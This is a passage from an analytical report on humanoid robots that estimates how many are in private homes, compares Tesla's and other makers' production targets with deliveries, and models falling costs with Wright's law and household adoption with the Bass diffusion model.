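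Whether humanoids can do chores also depends on what counts as a chore. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) wrote that he had never seen a humanoid complete one from start to finish. For laundry, that would mean emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away. Demonstrations usually show one of those steps. A robot that can only fold still saves its owner some work, but someone has to do the rest, which puts people near the robot while it is running.

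Crowe advised 1X to embrace remote control and sell NEO as a robot that cleaners operate from elsewhere. If 1X did so, deployment would depend less on progress in AI and more on the cost of operators.

### Other robots in homes

Several other companies want to sell household robots that do chores, but most are still testing or have yet to deliver. Elon Musk now expects Tesla to deliver its first Optimus robots to customers in late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Figure announced plans in 2025 to test its robots in homes. The start-up Sunday said in November 2025 that it would place its robot Memo, which has two arms on a wheeled base, with 50 families from late 2026. Both programs count as tests here because the companies choose the homes and watch the results closely.

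Chinese companies are also targeting the home market. UniX AI designed its Panther humanoid to make breakfast and clean rooms, according to Abdullahi in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. UBTECH has a home brand called UWORLD. Without delivery figures, the count can't include a firm number for either company.

Private buyers can already afford small humanoids such as Noetix's Bumi. Unitree launched another, the R1, in 2025 at about $5,900, and hobbyists can program it or make it dance. Neither robot does housework, but both matter for forecasting injuries, because a child is at least as likely to play with a dancing robot as to stand next to one loading a dishwasher.

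### How many there are

There seems to be no public count of humanoids in private homes, so the total has to be estimated from indirect evidence. The largest group is small robots that individuals have bought. In Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments for the first half of 2026, all uses outside the main categories, including private homes, made up at most 3%. If the same share held for the roughly 54,000 humanoids shipped between January 2025 and September 2026, at most about 1,600 went to private homes.

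The true number could be higher, because Counterpoint classifies robots by use and may put a hobbyist's robot under research or entertainment. Those two categories make up more than 60% of shipments, or about 32,000 robots if the share was the same throughout. If one in ten of those is in someone's home, that adds 3,200. The number could also be much lower, because the 3% covers other uses too. A range of 300 to 4,500 allows for both possibilities.

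The other rows in the table are rougher judgements. The row for 1X's testers is based on the few hundred robots that the Hayward factory had made motors for by April. Many of those robots would have stayed in laboratories and the factory.

| Humanoids in private homes, early December 2026 | Low | High | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, paying customers | 0 | 100 | Chores, partly by remote control |
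| NEO, 1X staff and invited testers | 30 | 300 | Testing chores |
| Other makers' chore robots | 10 | 100 | Mostly testing chores |
| Small humanoids that individuals bought | 300 | 4,500 | Entertainment and programming |
| Total | 340 | 5,000 | |

The first three rows give an estimate of 40 to 500 robots in the housework group. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 140, and the midpoint for the total is about 1,300, so roughly one in ten home humanoids does any housework. Most of those are being tested, and people operate many of them remotely for the harder chores. Probably no more than a few dozen, and possibly none, regularly finish chores for a paying household without a person's help.

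A fleet this small will provide little evidence about safety. If 140 robots each run for an hour a day, they accumulate about 51,000 robot-hours in a year. By the rule of three, a year without a treated injury would rule out only rates above one injury per 17,000 robot-hours. At that rate, ten thousand NEOs on the same schedule could injure more than 200 people a year. This limit may be too low for ordinary families, because 1X's employees know the robot's weaknesses and can keep their children away from it.

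## Manufacturers' targets and analysts' forecasts compared with results

Tesla has missed nearly every date and quantity it set for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Other American makers, such as 1X with NEO, have announced factory capacity and orders many times larger than their fleets. The biggest Chinese makers have done much better against their targets. Market analysts have been roughly right about the near term, and sometimes too cautious.

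### Tesla's record

Elon Musk introduced Optimus as a concept in August 2021 and suggested that a prototype would be complete within a year. Tesla unveiled one about a month late, on September 30, 2022, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022). Later targets proved less accurate. Musk's first date for production was 2023, according to Electrek's *Tesla is aiming to start production of its Optimus humanoid robot* (2022). Fortune (2022) reported that at the prototype's unveiling he said people could probably buy an Optimus within three to five years and guessed that it would cost less than $20,000.

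In April 2024, Musk said that Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025. By July he had moved those dates to 2025 and 2026 (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025 he said that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year, though he thought several thousand was more likely, and that he expected output to grow fivefold every year after that (Fortune, 2025). Starting from 10,000, that growth would have meant about 50,000 robots in 2026.

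Verdict, citing The Information, put production of Tesla's Optimus robot in the hundreds, against a goal of 5,000. Musk blamed part of the 2025 shortfall on Chinese export controls on the rare-earth materials in the robot's motors, and the head of the programme left in June (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 Musk admitted that Optimus was not in use in Tesla's factories "in a material way", according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026).

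The table lists eight targets that have come due or that Musk has given up. Delays are counted from the last day of the promised period.

| Target set | What Musk or Tesla promised | Result by early December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021 | Prototype within a year | Unveiled September 2022 | About 1 month |
| Apr 2022 | Production in 2023 | Early production announced October 2026 | 2.8 years |
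| Apr 2024 | Working in Tesla's factories by end of 2024 | Some basic tasks, but no material use in January 2026 | More than 1 year |
| Apr 2024 | Deliveries to other companies in 2025 | None, now due around end of 2027 | 2 years if the new date holds |
| Jun 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | No material use in January 2026 | More than 1 year if "by 2025" meant the start of the year |
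| Jul 2024, repeated Jan 2025 | Deliveries to other companies in 2026 | None, now due around end of 2027 | 1 year if the new date holds |
| Jan 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025 | Hundreds | Not yet known |
| Jan 2026 | Production to start before end of 2026 | Started by October 2026 | None |

Tesla met one of its eight targets on time. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives Tesla a (1 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 20% chance of meeting its next date. The targets overlap, so they amount to fewer than eight independent tests, and the one success is the most recent. The 20% is therefore a starting point, which evidence about the factory can raise or lower.

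### Where Optimus stands now

Tesla has started early production in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Most of the line is in place, but Musk said that reaching the full rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). He expects deliveries to outside companies to begin around the end of 2027. Lambert writes that Tesla still has to fix the robot's hands, AI, and durability, including making sure it does not wear out after a month of use.

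Tesla disclosed no Optimus output, orders or revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and left the robot's capacity entry blank (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026). In April, Musk had declined to set a production target for the year. He said that the robot had more than 10,000 unique parts and that output would rise only as fast as the slowest of them (Electrek, *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year*, 2026). Even if each of 10,000 parts independently had a 99.99% chance of arriving on time and working, the chance that all of them did would be only 37%.

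The delivery date has been steadier in 2026. At Davos in January, Musk said that sales to the public would begin by the end of 2027 (eWeek, *Elon Musk*, 2026). On December 3, he told shareholders that a useful robot made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027 and that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

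Between April 2024 and December 2026, Tesla's date for outside deliveries moved back 24 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. Deliveries therefore came only 8 months closer in 32 months, or one month closer for every four that passed. At that rate, the remaining 13 months would take 52, and outside deliveries would start in early 2031. If the date holds, as it has since January, they will start at the end of 2027. A start in 2028 or 2029 looks more likely than either, because Tesla now has a production line but has not settled the design of the hand.

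Even successful production may not put many robots near the public at first. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", because it has no fleet of robots already collecting data as its cars do. These robots could accumulate millions of robot-hours, but the people within reach would mostly be Tesla employees.

### Capacity, orders and deliveries

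A manufacturer can quote its factory's capacity, its orders or its deliveries, and these numbers can differ widely. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, said in mid-2026 that it could deliver 5,000 humanoids that year, had about 1,000 orders and had made a few hundred, according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026).

In 2023, Agility announced a factory in Oregon that could eventually make more than 10,000 Digits a year. The estimate of 40 to 150 Digits worldwide, cited earlier, is 0.4% to 1.5% of one year's capacity. Agility never said it would run the factory at full capacity by 2026, but the gap shows that planned capacity is a poor guide to the number of robots in use. Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, likewise plans a factory for 30,000 robots a year while it ships its first Atlas humanoids to Hyundai's plants.

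Figure set a goal in 2025 of producing 100,000 robots over four years. Omdia, cited by Chan, estimated that Figure shipped a few hundred robots or fewer that year. If it shipped 300, its annual output would have to multiply by about 6.6 three years in a row to total 100,000 over the four years, reaching roughly 86,000 in the last year. The company still has time, but it would have to grow much faster than the industry as a whole.

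| Company | Target or capacity | Robots made or delivered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | About 10,000 built in 2025 | Hundreds (100 to 900) | 1% to 9% |
| Agility | Capacity of 10,000 a year | 40 to 150 in total | 0.4% to 1.5% |
| Figure | 100,000 over four years | A few hundred or less in the first year | At most about 0.5% so far |
| Matrix Robotics | Capacity of 5,000 in 2026 | A few hundred by June (200 to 500) | 4% to 10% |
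| UBTECH | 2,000 to 3,000 in 2026, later 5,000 | About 1,000 in the first half | 33% to 50%, later 20% |
| AgiBot | Up to 5,000 in 2025 | 5,168 | 103% or more |

Only the Tesla and AgiBot rows compare a target with the result for a finished period. The Figure and UBTECH ratios will rise as their deadlines approach, and the Agility and Matrix ratios measure unused capacity.

How far a target exceeds the previous year's output may matter more than the company's nationality. UBTECH's original target was two to three times the 1,000 humanoids Omdia counted for it in 2025, while Tesla had made almost none before it set its target of 10,000. A forecaster might therefore accept most of a target that is two or three times last year's output and heavily discount one that is 20 times as high. Applying Tesla's own ratio of 1% to 9% to its million-a-year line would give 10,000 to 90,000 robots a year,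 and applying Agility's would give 4,000 to 15,000. These estimates are crude, but they are better guides to Tesla's output in the late 2020s than the line's capacity.

### The makers that delivered

Press reports in early 2025 put AgiBot's target for the year at up to 5,000 robots, about the same as one of the targets attributed to Tesla. AgiBot met its target, then shipped more robots in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Unitree also shipped thousands of humanoids in 2025 and made a profit of 278 million yuan (about $41 million) on revenue of 1.7 billion yuan, according to Chan. The profit suggests that Unitree was not simply giving robots away to raise its shipment numbers.

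UBTECH's management now expects to ship 5,000 Walker S factory robots in 2026, up from its original guidance of 2,000 to 3,000, according to Counterpoint Research. But the company delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. It would need to ship at least 4,000 Walker S robots in the second half to reach the new figure, compared with at least 1,000 to reach the low end of the old one. The higher guidance shows that UBTECH saw strong demand, but not whether it can build that many robots.

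These successes are only partial evidence that American companies will deliver the robots they are promising. The small models that make up much of AgiBot's and Unitree's sales need to walk and gesture but do not need reliable hands. Musk's goal of having thousands of robots do useful factory work was harder. State-owned enterprises also supported demand in China. Morgan Stanley found that they placed many of the 2025 orders, which were worth more than 2 billion yuan in total. The Chinese government warned that year of a possible bubble.

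The choice of companies biases any such comparison. Journalists follow Tesla closely and report its missed targets, but a small firm's may go unreported. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, but the five largest makers worldwide accounted for 86% of shipments in the first half of 2026. The rest shipped about 3,100 robots, or roughly 23 each if there were 135 of them. Many of those firms presumably had ambitious plans too, so if their targets were in the table, the typical delivery ratio would probably be low in China as well, even though the total number of robots has grown quickly.

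Adding up company targets is a bad way to forecast the world fleet, because the total includes the targets of firms that will miss them. A few firms will probably grow as fast as they promise, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

### How analysts' forecasts have fared

Analysts forecast shipments for the whole market, so one company's failure affects their forecasts less than it affects that company's own target. Bank of America predicted in 2025 that manufacturers would ship 18,000 humanoids that year. Later counts ranged from about 13,000 to just over 18,000, so the forecast was somewhere between roughly right and about 40% too high.

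Morgan Stanley, by contrast, underestimated sales. It first expected 14,000 humanoids to be sold in China in 2026, then doubled the forecast to 28,000 in January. If 78% of the 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide by the end of September went to Chinese customers, they had already received almost 30,000. The comparison is inexact because Morgan Stanley leaves out robots that companies build for themselves, but its original forecast was clearly much too low.

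In August, Counterpoint Research forecast 50,000 shipments for 2026. Makers need to ship only 12,000 robots in the fourth quarter to reach that total, compared with 16,000 in the third. The forecast of 60,000 that TechNode reported alongside Smart Analytics Global's half-year count looks harder to reach. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 robots in the first half, so makers would need to ship nearly 41,000 in the second. Neither forecast is a demanding test, since both were published after half the year was over.

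Forecasts for 2030 depend on how long the current growth lasts. If the fourth quarter matches the third, makers will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. The last column of the table shows the annual growth needed to get from 54,000 to each forecast.

| Forecaster | Forecast of annual shipments | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | 250,000 in 2030 | 47% |
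| Smart Analytics Global, 2026 | 500,000 in 2030 | 74% |
| Bank of America, 2025 | 1 million in 2030 | 107% |
| Omdia, 2026 | 1 million by the early 2030s (2032 assumed) | 63% |

All of these growth rates are well below the present one, so the forecasts could come true even if growth slowed. But shipments would have to keep growing quickly for four to six years, and today's main customers, laboratories and entertainers, need only so many robots and may not be able to sustain that growth. Counterpoint Research expects service and industrial work to replace them as the main source of growth within five years, which depends on the robots becoming useful. Omdia's forecast may also cover more than humanoids, since Chan says it is for "advanced robots".

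The long-range forecasts are much less informative. In 2024 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the humanoid market in 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion, little more than a year after making it, and raised its shipment forecast to 1.4 million robots. Morgan Stanley expects about 1 billion humanoids to be in use by 2050, and Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060. These two forecasts differ most on how many will be in homes, which matters a great deal for injuries. Morgan Stanley expects only about 80 million in homes, while Bank of America expects most of its 3 billion to be there. That is at least 18 times as many, far more than the ten extra years would explain unless home sales rose sharply in the 2050s.

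### Rodney Brooks's case against humanoids

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that people rely on touch when they use their hands, which contain about 17,000 sensors for light touch alone. Companies that train robots on videos of people working collect no touch data, and more video would not provide it.

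Figure and 1X have begun to add touch sensors. These are much cruder than skin, but a robot may not need human dexterity to load a dishwasher. Still, Musk has admitted that the hand is Tesla's main hardware problem, which supports Brooks's view that the difficulty lies in the hands.

Brooks has also published dated predictions, which are easier to check. In 2018 he wrote that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would not exist as a laboratory demonstration before 2026, as an expensive product before 2030 or as an affordable one before 2035. He will have been too pessimistic about the second date if 1X delivers NEO in quantity before 2030 and it can get around ordinary houses. Nobody has yet shown that any product has this ability.

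Brooks could be right about dexterity and humanoids could still sell in large numbers. In 2026, customers bought tens of thousands of humanoids that cannot do much with their hands. Brooks expects that in 15 years many robots will be called "humanoid" but will have wheels and grippers and do specialised jobs. Galbot's two-armed wheeled robots already fit that description. He also advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot because of the energy it releases when it falls. People could not keep that distance at home, so if he is right about the danger, walking robots will either stay out of most homes or have to be small and light.

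### Forecasting questions about home humanoids

Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask people for probabilities on questions with fixed rules for deciding the answer. A forecast of when 1,000 households will own a humanoid can depend heavily on those rules. That threshold may already have been passed if small entertainment models count, but it is still far off if the robot must regularly finish chores without a remote operator.

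Forecasters could test Musk's latest statement by asking whether Tesla will deliver an Optimus to a paying household by December 31, 2027. His record suggests a probability of about 20%, but the true chance is probably lower because Tesla plans to supply industrial customers first. Delivery to any outside customer is more likely, perhaps 25% to 35%, since a single robot handed to a friendly company would be enough. Neither question would help much in forecasting injuries. It would be more useful to ask how many humanoids households will switch on at least once a week in 2030, but answering that would require a survey.

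## Falling costs and the spread of earlier household machines

Lower prices would help makers find customers beyond laboratories and entertainers. If humanoids get cheaper as fast as comparable machines have, a robot that costs $20,000 today would cost roughly $8,000 to $13,000 once makers have shipped a million. But household machines have often taken more than ten years to spread from 1% to 10% of homes, and paying a full-time remote operator would make a robot expensive even if the hardware were free.

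### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell as manufacturers made more of them. Each doubling of total production lowered the cost by about the same percentage. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls this relationship Wright's law. In symbols:

C(x) = C₁ x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units ever made, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A b of 0.234 gives a learning rate of 15%, and 0.322 gives 20%.

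Makers shipped about 54,000 humanoids in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. That total must double 4.2 times to reach one million (log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 54,000) = 4.2). At a 15% learning rate, a $20,000 robot would then cost $20,000 × 0.85^4.2, or about $10,100. At 20%, it would cost about $7,800. If shipments grow by 74% a year, the rate needed to meet Smart Analytics Global's forecast for 2030, the millionth robot will ship during 2030.

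According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), the law applies only once a technology is on the market, and costs can rise before then. Humanoids that do housework have barely reached the market.

It is also hard to prove that higher production volume causes costs to fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Wright's law with a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. The two give similar forecasts when production grows smoothly. If humanoid sales stalled, the forecasts would differ, because Wright's law would predict that costs almost stop falling.

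### Learning rates of comparable products

Unitree's robot dogs are probably the closest comparison, because they share some parts with its humanoids. Unitree's reported costs work out at about 22,300 yuan per dog in 2022 and 12,100 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Its cumulative sales since the start of 2022 rose from 2,400 to 30,600 dogs between those periods, which is 3.7 doublings and gives a learning rate of about 15%. Including dogs sold before 2022 would mean fewer doublings and a higher learning rate, but any such figure is rough because the mix of models changed.

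The same calculation for Unitree's humanoids gives only 8% between 2024 and 2025, even though sales shifted towards a smaller model. Presumably, producing robot dogs had already made the shared parts cheaper. If so, counting only humanoids understates manufacturers' existing experience and overstates how far costs will fall.

Lithium-ion cells became about 13% cheaper per year, according to *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020), while a range of chemical technologies averaged 6.1% and energy technologies 4.8%. Researchers usually put the learning rate for the cells near 20%. Published learning rates for large household appliances range from about 10% for refrigerators to nearly 30% for washing machines.

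The cost of specialised parts can fall more slowly. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013), a plan for a particle accelerator, forecasts that component costs will fall by 5% to 15% per doubling, and uses 5% where no manufacturing study exists. ABI Research's *Collaborative Robot Average Selling Prices by Payload* (2024) gives a 2.2% annual fall in the price of collaborative robots (arms designed to work near people), from $33,871 to $27,714. If cumulative sales grew by 25% a year, the learning rate would be about 7%.

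ARK Invest's *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* uses the most optimistic learning rate, about 50% for industrial robots. The firm predicted sales of 3.4 million robots in 2025, at less than $11,000 each. Factories installed only about 540,000 in 2024, so the sales forecast was almost certainly far too high.

| Learning rate | Comparable product | Cost of a $20,000 robot after 4.2 doublings |
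|---|---|---|
| 5% | Accelerator parts, cautious estimate | $16,100 |
| 10% | Refrigerators | $12,800 |
| 15% | Unitree's robot dogs | $10,100 |
| 20% | Lithium-ion cells | $7,800 |
| 50% | Industrial robots, according to ARK Invest | $1,100 |

The three middle rows are the most plausible for a whole humanoid, which combines mass-produced motors and batteries with specialised gears and hands.

### What humanoids have sold for

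Unitree's cheapest humanoid costs 93% less than its first, which came out about two years earlier. SVC Online's *Unitree Introducing* lists starting prices of $90,000 for the full-size H1, $16,000 for the G1 and $5,900 for the R1, which went on sale in July 2025.

Most of the fall in humanoid robot prices comes from making smaller robots. *China's Unitree prices new humanoid robot at deep discount to 2024 model* (Li and Woo, 2025) gives the R1's weight as about 25 kg and the G1's as 35 kg. It also gives the G1's starting price in China as 99,000 yuan at its launch in 2024. That price had fallen only 14% by 2026, to 85,000 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

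| Robot | Year of price | Starting price |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1, full-size | 2025 | $90,000 |
| 1X NEO | 2025 | $20,000 |
| Unitree G1 | 2024 | 99,000 yuan in China |
| Unitree G1 | 2026 | 85,000 yuan in China (about $12,000) |
| EngineAI PM01 | Early 2025 | $13,700 |
| Unitree R1 | 2025 | 39,900 yuan in China ($5,566) |
| Unitree R1 Air | 2026 | 29,900 yuan in China ($4,300) |
| Unitree R1, two arms on a fixed or mobile base | 2026 | 26,900 yuan in China ($3,930) |

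*Humanoid Robot Price Break* gives the price of the PM01, and CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026) gives the price of the two-armed R1. Yicai Global puts comparable robots from outside China at $30,000 to more than $130,000.

Starting prices leave out equipment that many buyers need. In early 2025, Unitree's G1 cost $16,000 with three-finger hands and $21,000 with five-finger hands. Unitree's revenue from humanoids was 868 million yuan in 2025, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, and Unitree sold 5,217 of them in 2025. The average price that year was therefore about 166,000 yuan, or $23,000, which was 36% less than in 2024.

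Prices can also fall because a company accepts less profit. Unitree's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 58.4% to 50.6% between the first and third quarters of 2026, as Z Finance reported in *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). If each product's production cost stayed the same, that drop would correspond to a 16% price cut. Unitree can't repeat such cuts indefinitely. Its quarterly profit was already 17% lower than a year earlier, partly because it had more than tripled its research spending, according to 胡's *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (2026).

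### Estimates of the cost of parts

Published estimates of what a humanoid costs to build differ widely, mainly because they describe different machines.

| Estimate | Recent cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, January 2024 | $30,000 to $150,000, down from $50,000 to $250,000 a year earlier | Further falls, no single figure |
| Bank of America, 2025 and 2026 | $35,000 in 2025, using mostly Chinese parts | Below $17,000 by 2030 |
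| McKinsey | $30,000 to $150,000 | Industry target below $20,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | About $200,000 in 2024, whole robot in rich countries | $150,000 by 2028, $50,000 by 2050 |

The Goldman Sachs report *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024) attributes the 40% fall in cost in one year mainly to cheaper components and a wider choice of suppliers. Makers had been using the best parts available to laboratories. They can switch from those to cheaper parts only once, so the 40% fall is weak evidence about the learning rate.

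Bank of America's cost forecast depends on how many robots ship. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) projects 1.2 million humanoid shipments in 2030 and about 2.9 million in total from 2025 to 2030. Halving the cost over those seven doublings of cumulative shipments implies a learning rate of about 10%. The bank projects 90,000 shipments in 2026, but Counterpoint's data point to about 54,000, so costs may fall later than the bank expects.

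The $35,000 estimate also assumes fairly simple hands. *Humanoid robots 101* (Bank of America Institute, 2025) bases it on a robot with 30 actuators (motor units that move its joints) and hands with six degrees of freedom each, while NEO's hands have 22 each. NEO's $20,000 price may therefore not cover its parts, although 1X saves money by making its own motors. If 1X sells the first robots at a loss, cheaper production will reduce the loss before it reduces the price.

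Some humanoids already sell for much less than the price Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts for 2050. Its figures make sense only for large, highly capable machines. Unitree's G1 is smaller and less capable. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) estimates that Unitree earns a 67% gross margin on a G1 priced at $27,300, which implies a production cost of about $9,000. The G1 at that price is presumably better equipped than the cheapest version.

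### Parts and repairs that may stay expensive

Actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid robot's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The motors inside them should get cheaper, because factories already make similar ones in large numbers for electric cars. Batteries, cameras and power electronics have the same advantage.

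Many humanoids use gears and screws that are hard to make in large numbers. Few companies can make strain-wave gears, a type of compact gearbox, precisely enough. Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, are slow to make. In early 2024, Du and Isayama reported that each one took an hour or more. Suppliers could not easily increase their output of the precision grinding machines needed, and 95% of the equipment came from outside China.

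Better design can avoid some of these parts. Unitree uses stronger motors with simple planetary gears, which Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate are up to 80% cheaper than strain-wave gears. However, the motors produce more heat because they have to supply force that a larger gearbox would otherwise provide.

Hands may account for a larger share of a robot's cost as robots become more useful. McKinsey counts 28 joint actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its hands. Force sensors, which a robot needs to grip objects without crushing them, require careful calibration, and the car industry isn't driving down their price.

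Suppose 60% of a $20,000 robot's cost falls by 20% per doubling and the other 40% by only 5%. After 4.2 doublings, the first part costs $4,700 and the second $6,400, for a total of about $11,100. The second part has grown from 40% of the cost to 58%, so each later doubling saves less.

Repairs take a technician's time, which doesn't get cheaper when a factory makes more robots. Bank of America lists expensive repairs among the obstacles to wider use. Spare parts should get cheaper, and a large fleet could support local repair shops, but a household robot that needs a specialist visit every few months would still be costly to own.

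### The cost of an hour of housework

NEO's operator could cost more than the robot. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would pay for about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for hardware, repairs or profit. If a human cleaner charges $40 an hour, a plausible American price, the same fee would pay for about three hours of cleaning a week.

The hardware is easier to pay for. If a $20,000 robot lasts five years and repairs cost 10% of its price per year, owning it costs $500 a month, or $8.33 an hour at 60 hours of use a month. The table also includes the cost of an operator paid $20 an hour, who controls the robot either all the time or a quarter of the time.

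| Robot price | Operator's share of the time | Hardware and repairs per hour | Operator per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100% | $8.33 | $20.00 | $28.33 |
| $10,000 | 100% | $4.17 | $20.00 | $24.17 |
| $20,000 | 25% | $8.33 | $5.00 | $13.33 |
| $10,000 | 25% | $4.17 | $5.00 | $9.17 |

Halving the robot's price saves about $4 an hour, while cutting the operator's share to a quarter saves $15. Better AI would therefore lower the cost much more than cheaper hardware. A company could also hire operators in countries with lower wages. At $5 an hour, $499 a month would buy about 100 hours of their time.

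These costs are per robot-hour, and a slow robot needs more hours. If the $20,000 robot takes three times as long as a cleaner, doing one hour of the cleaner's work costs $40 with a part-time operator, the same as hiring the cleaner, and $85 with a full-time operator. Some people would pay extra for help that is available every day, but others would not want a robot running for three hours to do one hour of cleaning.

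### Payback claims in workplaces

A workplace can use a robot for more hours than a household can, which makes the expense easier to justify. Agility's planned rent for Digit, $8,500 a month, comes to $49 an hour if the robot works one eight-hour shift on weekdays, but $17 an hour if it works two shifts every day. If the robot works half as fast as a person, the work a person would do in an hour costs $98 or $35.

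The research firm IDTechEx calculates that a humanoid could pay for itself in about six months with heavy use and 15 months with medium use. According to Humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030*, the firm expects the average price to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 by 2030, but warns that returns will not improve at the same rate as prices fall. IDC put the average price for the first half of 2026 already below $30,000, probably because small models made up so much of the market.

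Du and Isayama expected factory humanoids to become economically viable between 2024 and 2027, and consumer ones between 2028 and 2031. They assumed a robot would be twice as efficient as a human worker. A robot half as efficient as a worker would do a quarter of the work they assumed, so it would take roughly four times as long to pay for itself, not counting repairs. GXO, which has used humanoids since 2024, says it has not yet earned a return on them.

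Ordinary industrial robots can pay for themselves quickly. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy found an average payback period of 1.5 years in its case studies and considers robots' capabilities the main limit on their use. But companies chose those robots for tasks the robots could already do. By contrast, Hannover Messe's *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results* suggests that manufacturers mainly want early experience with humanoids so that they don't fall behind competitors. Such buyers may order a few robots at almost any price but won't order thousands until the robots save them money.

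### How household machines spread

Even when people can afford a new machine, they don't all buy it at once. In 1969 Frank Bass published a model in which some people buy on their own initiative and others follow those who already own the product. Let F(t) be the share of eventual buyers who have bought by year t, and f(t) the rate at which that share grows:

f(t) = (p + qF(t)) × (1 − F(t))

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which people buy without being influenced by owners. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing owners lead others to buy. Sales start slowly if p is small, accelerate as owners become common, and slow when few potential buyers remain. Across many consumer products, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. A forecast also needs an estimate of how many households will ever buy.

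Robot vacuums are the most successful home robots so far. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 at about $200 and had sold a million by late 2004. The share of American homes with a robot vacuum probably passed 1% around 2005 and 10% around 2018. If 30% of homes eventually buy one, a Bass curve with p = 0.012 and q = 0.09 reproduces those dates. The low q means that owners did little to persuade others to buy one, perhaps because early models got stuck on rugs and cables.

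Dishwashers took longer to spread. Josephine Cochrane patented a practical one in 1886, and companies were selling electric models for homes by the 1920s. The share of US homes with one probably passed 1% in the 1940s and 10% in the 1960s, and reached 50% only around 2000. The need for plumbing and kitchen space delayed adoption, and lower prices alone could not solve that problem. Stairs, clutter and small rooms could similarly delay the adoption of humanoids.

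Many home robots never reached close to 1% of households. The makers of Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, took first orders in 2014 and planned to deliver in 2015. They shipped it in 2017 for $899, sold the company's assets the next year and then announced that Jibo's servers would shut down. Mayfield Robotics cancelled its rolling robot Kuri in 2018 before delivering most orders. A reference class of only Roombas and dishwashers would leave out these failures and make rapid adoption look more likely than it is.

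For home humanoids, the early forecast depends almost entirely on p. The table assumes that 20% of America's roughly 133 million households will eventually buy one and that q is 0.3.

| p | Homes after 4 years | Years to 1% of homes | Years to 10% of homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21,000 | 17 | 27 |
| 0.0004 | 82,000 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 200,000 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 2 million | 3 | 11 |

If all 10,000 NEO reservations became American sales in the first year, p would be about 0.0004, as in the second row. If sales begin in 2027, about 10% of American homes would then have a humanoid around 2049. Morgan Stanley forecasts 10% by 2050, but the agreement is partly luck, since a different ceiling or q would move the 2049 date by years. In Morgan Stanley's forecast, ownership ranges from 3% of households earning $50,000–$75,000 to 33% of those earning over $200,000. Bank of America Institute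 does not expect mass adoption in homes until 2035.

The last row is hard to believe for a $20,000 machine. People would have to adopt humanoids almost as readily as they adopted the Roomba, which cost a hundredth as much and did one job without supervision. The last row might be realistic for small entertainment robots that cost about as much as a games console, but those could go out of fashion, as Jibo did.

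### Whether reliability matters more than price

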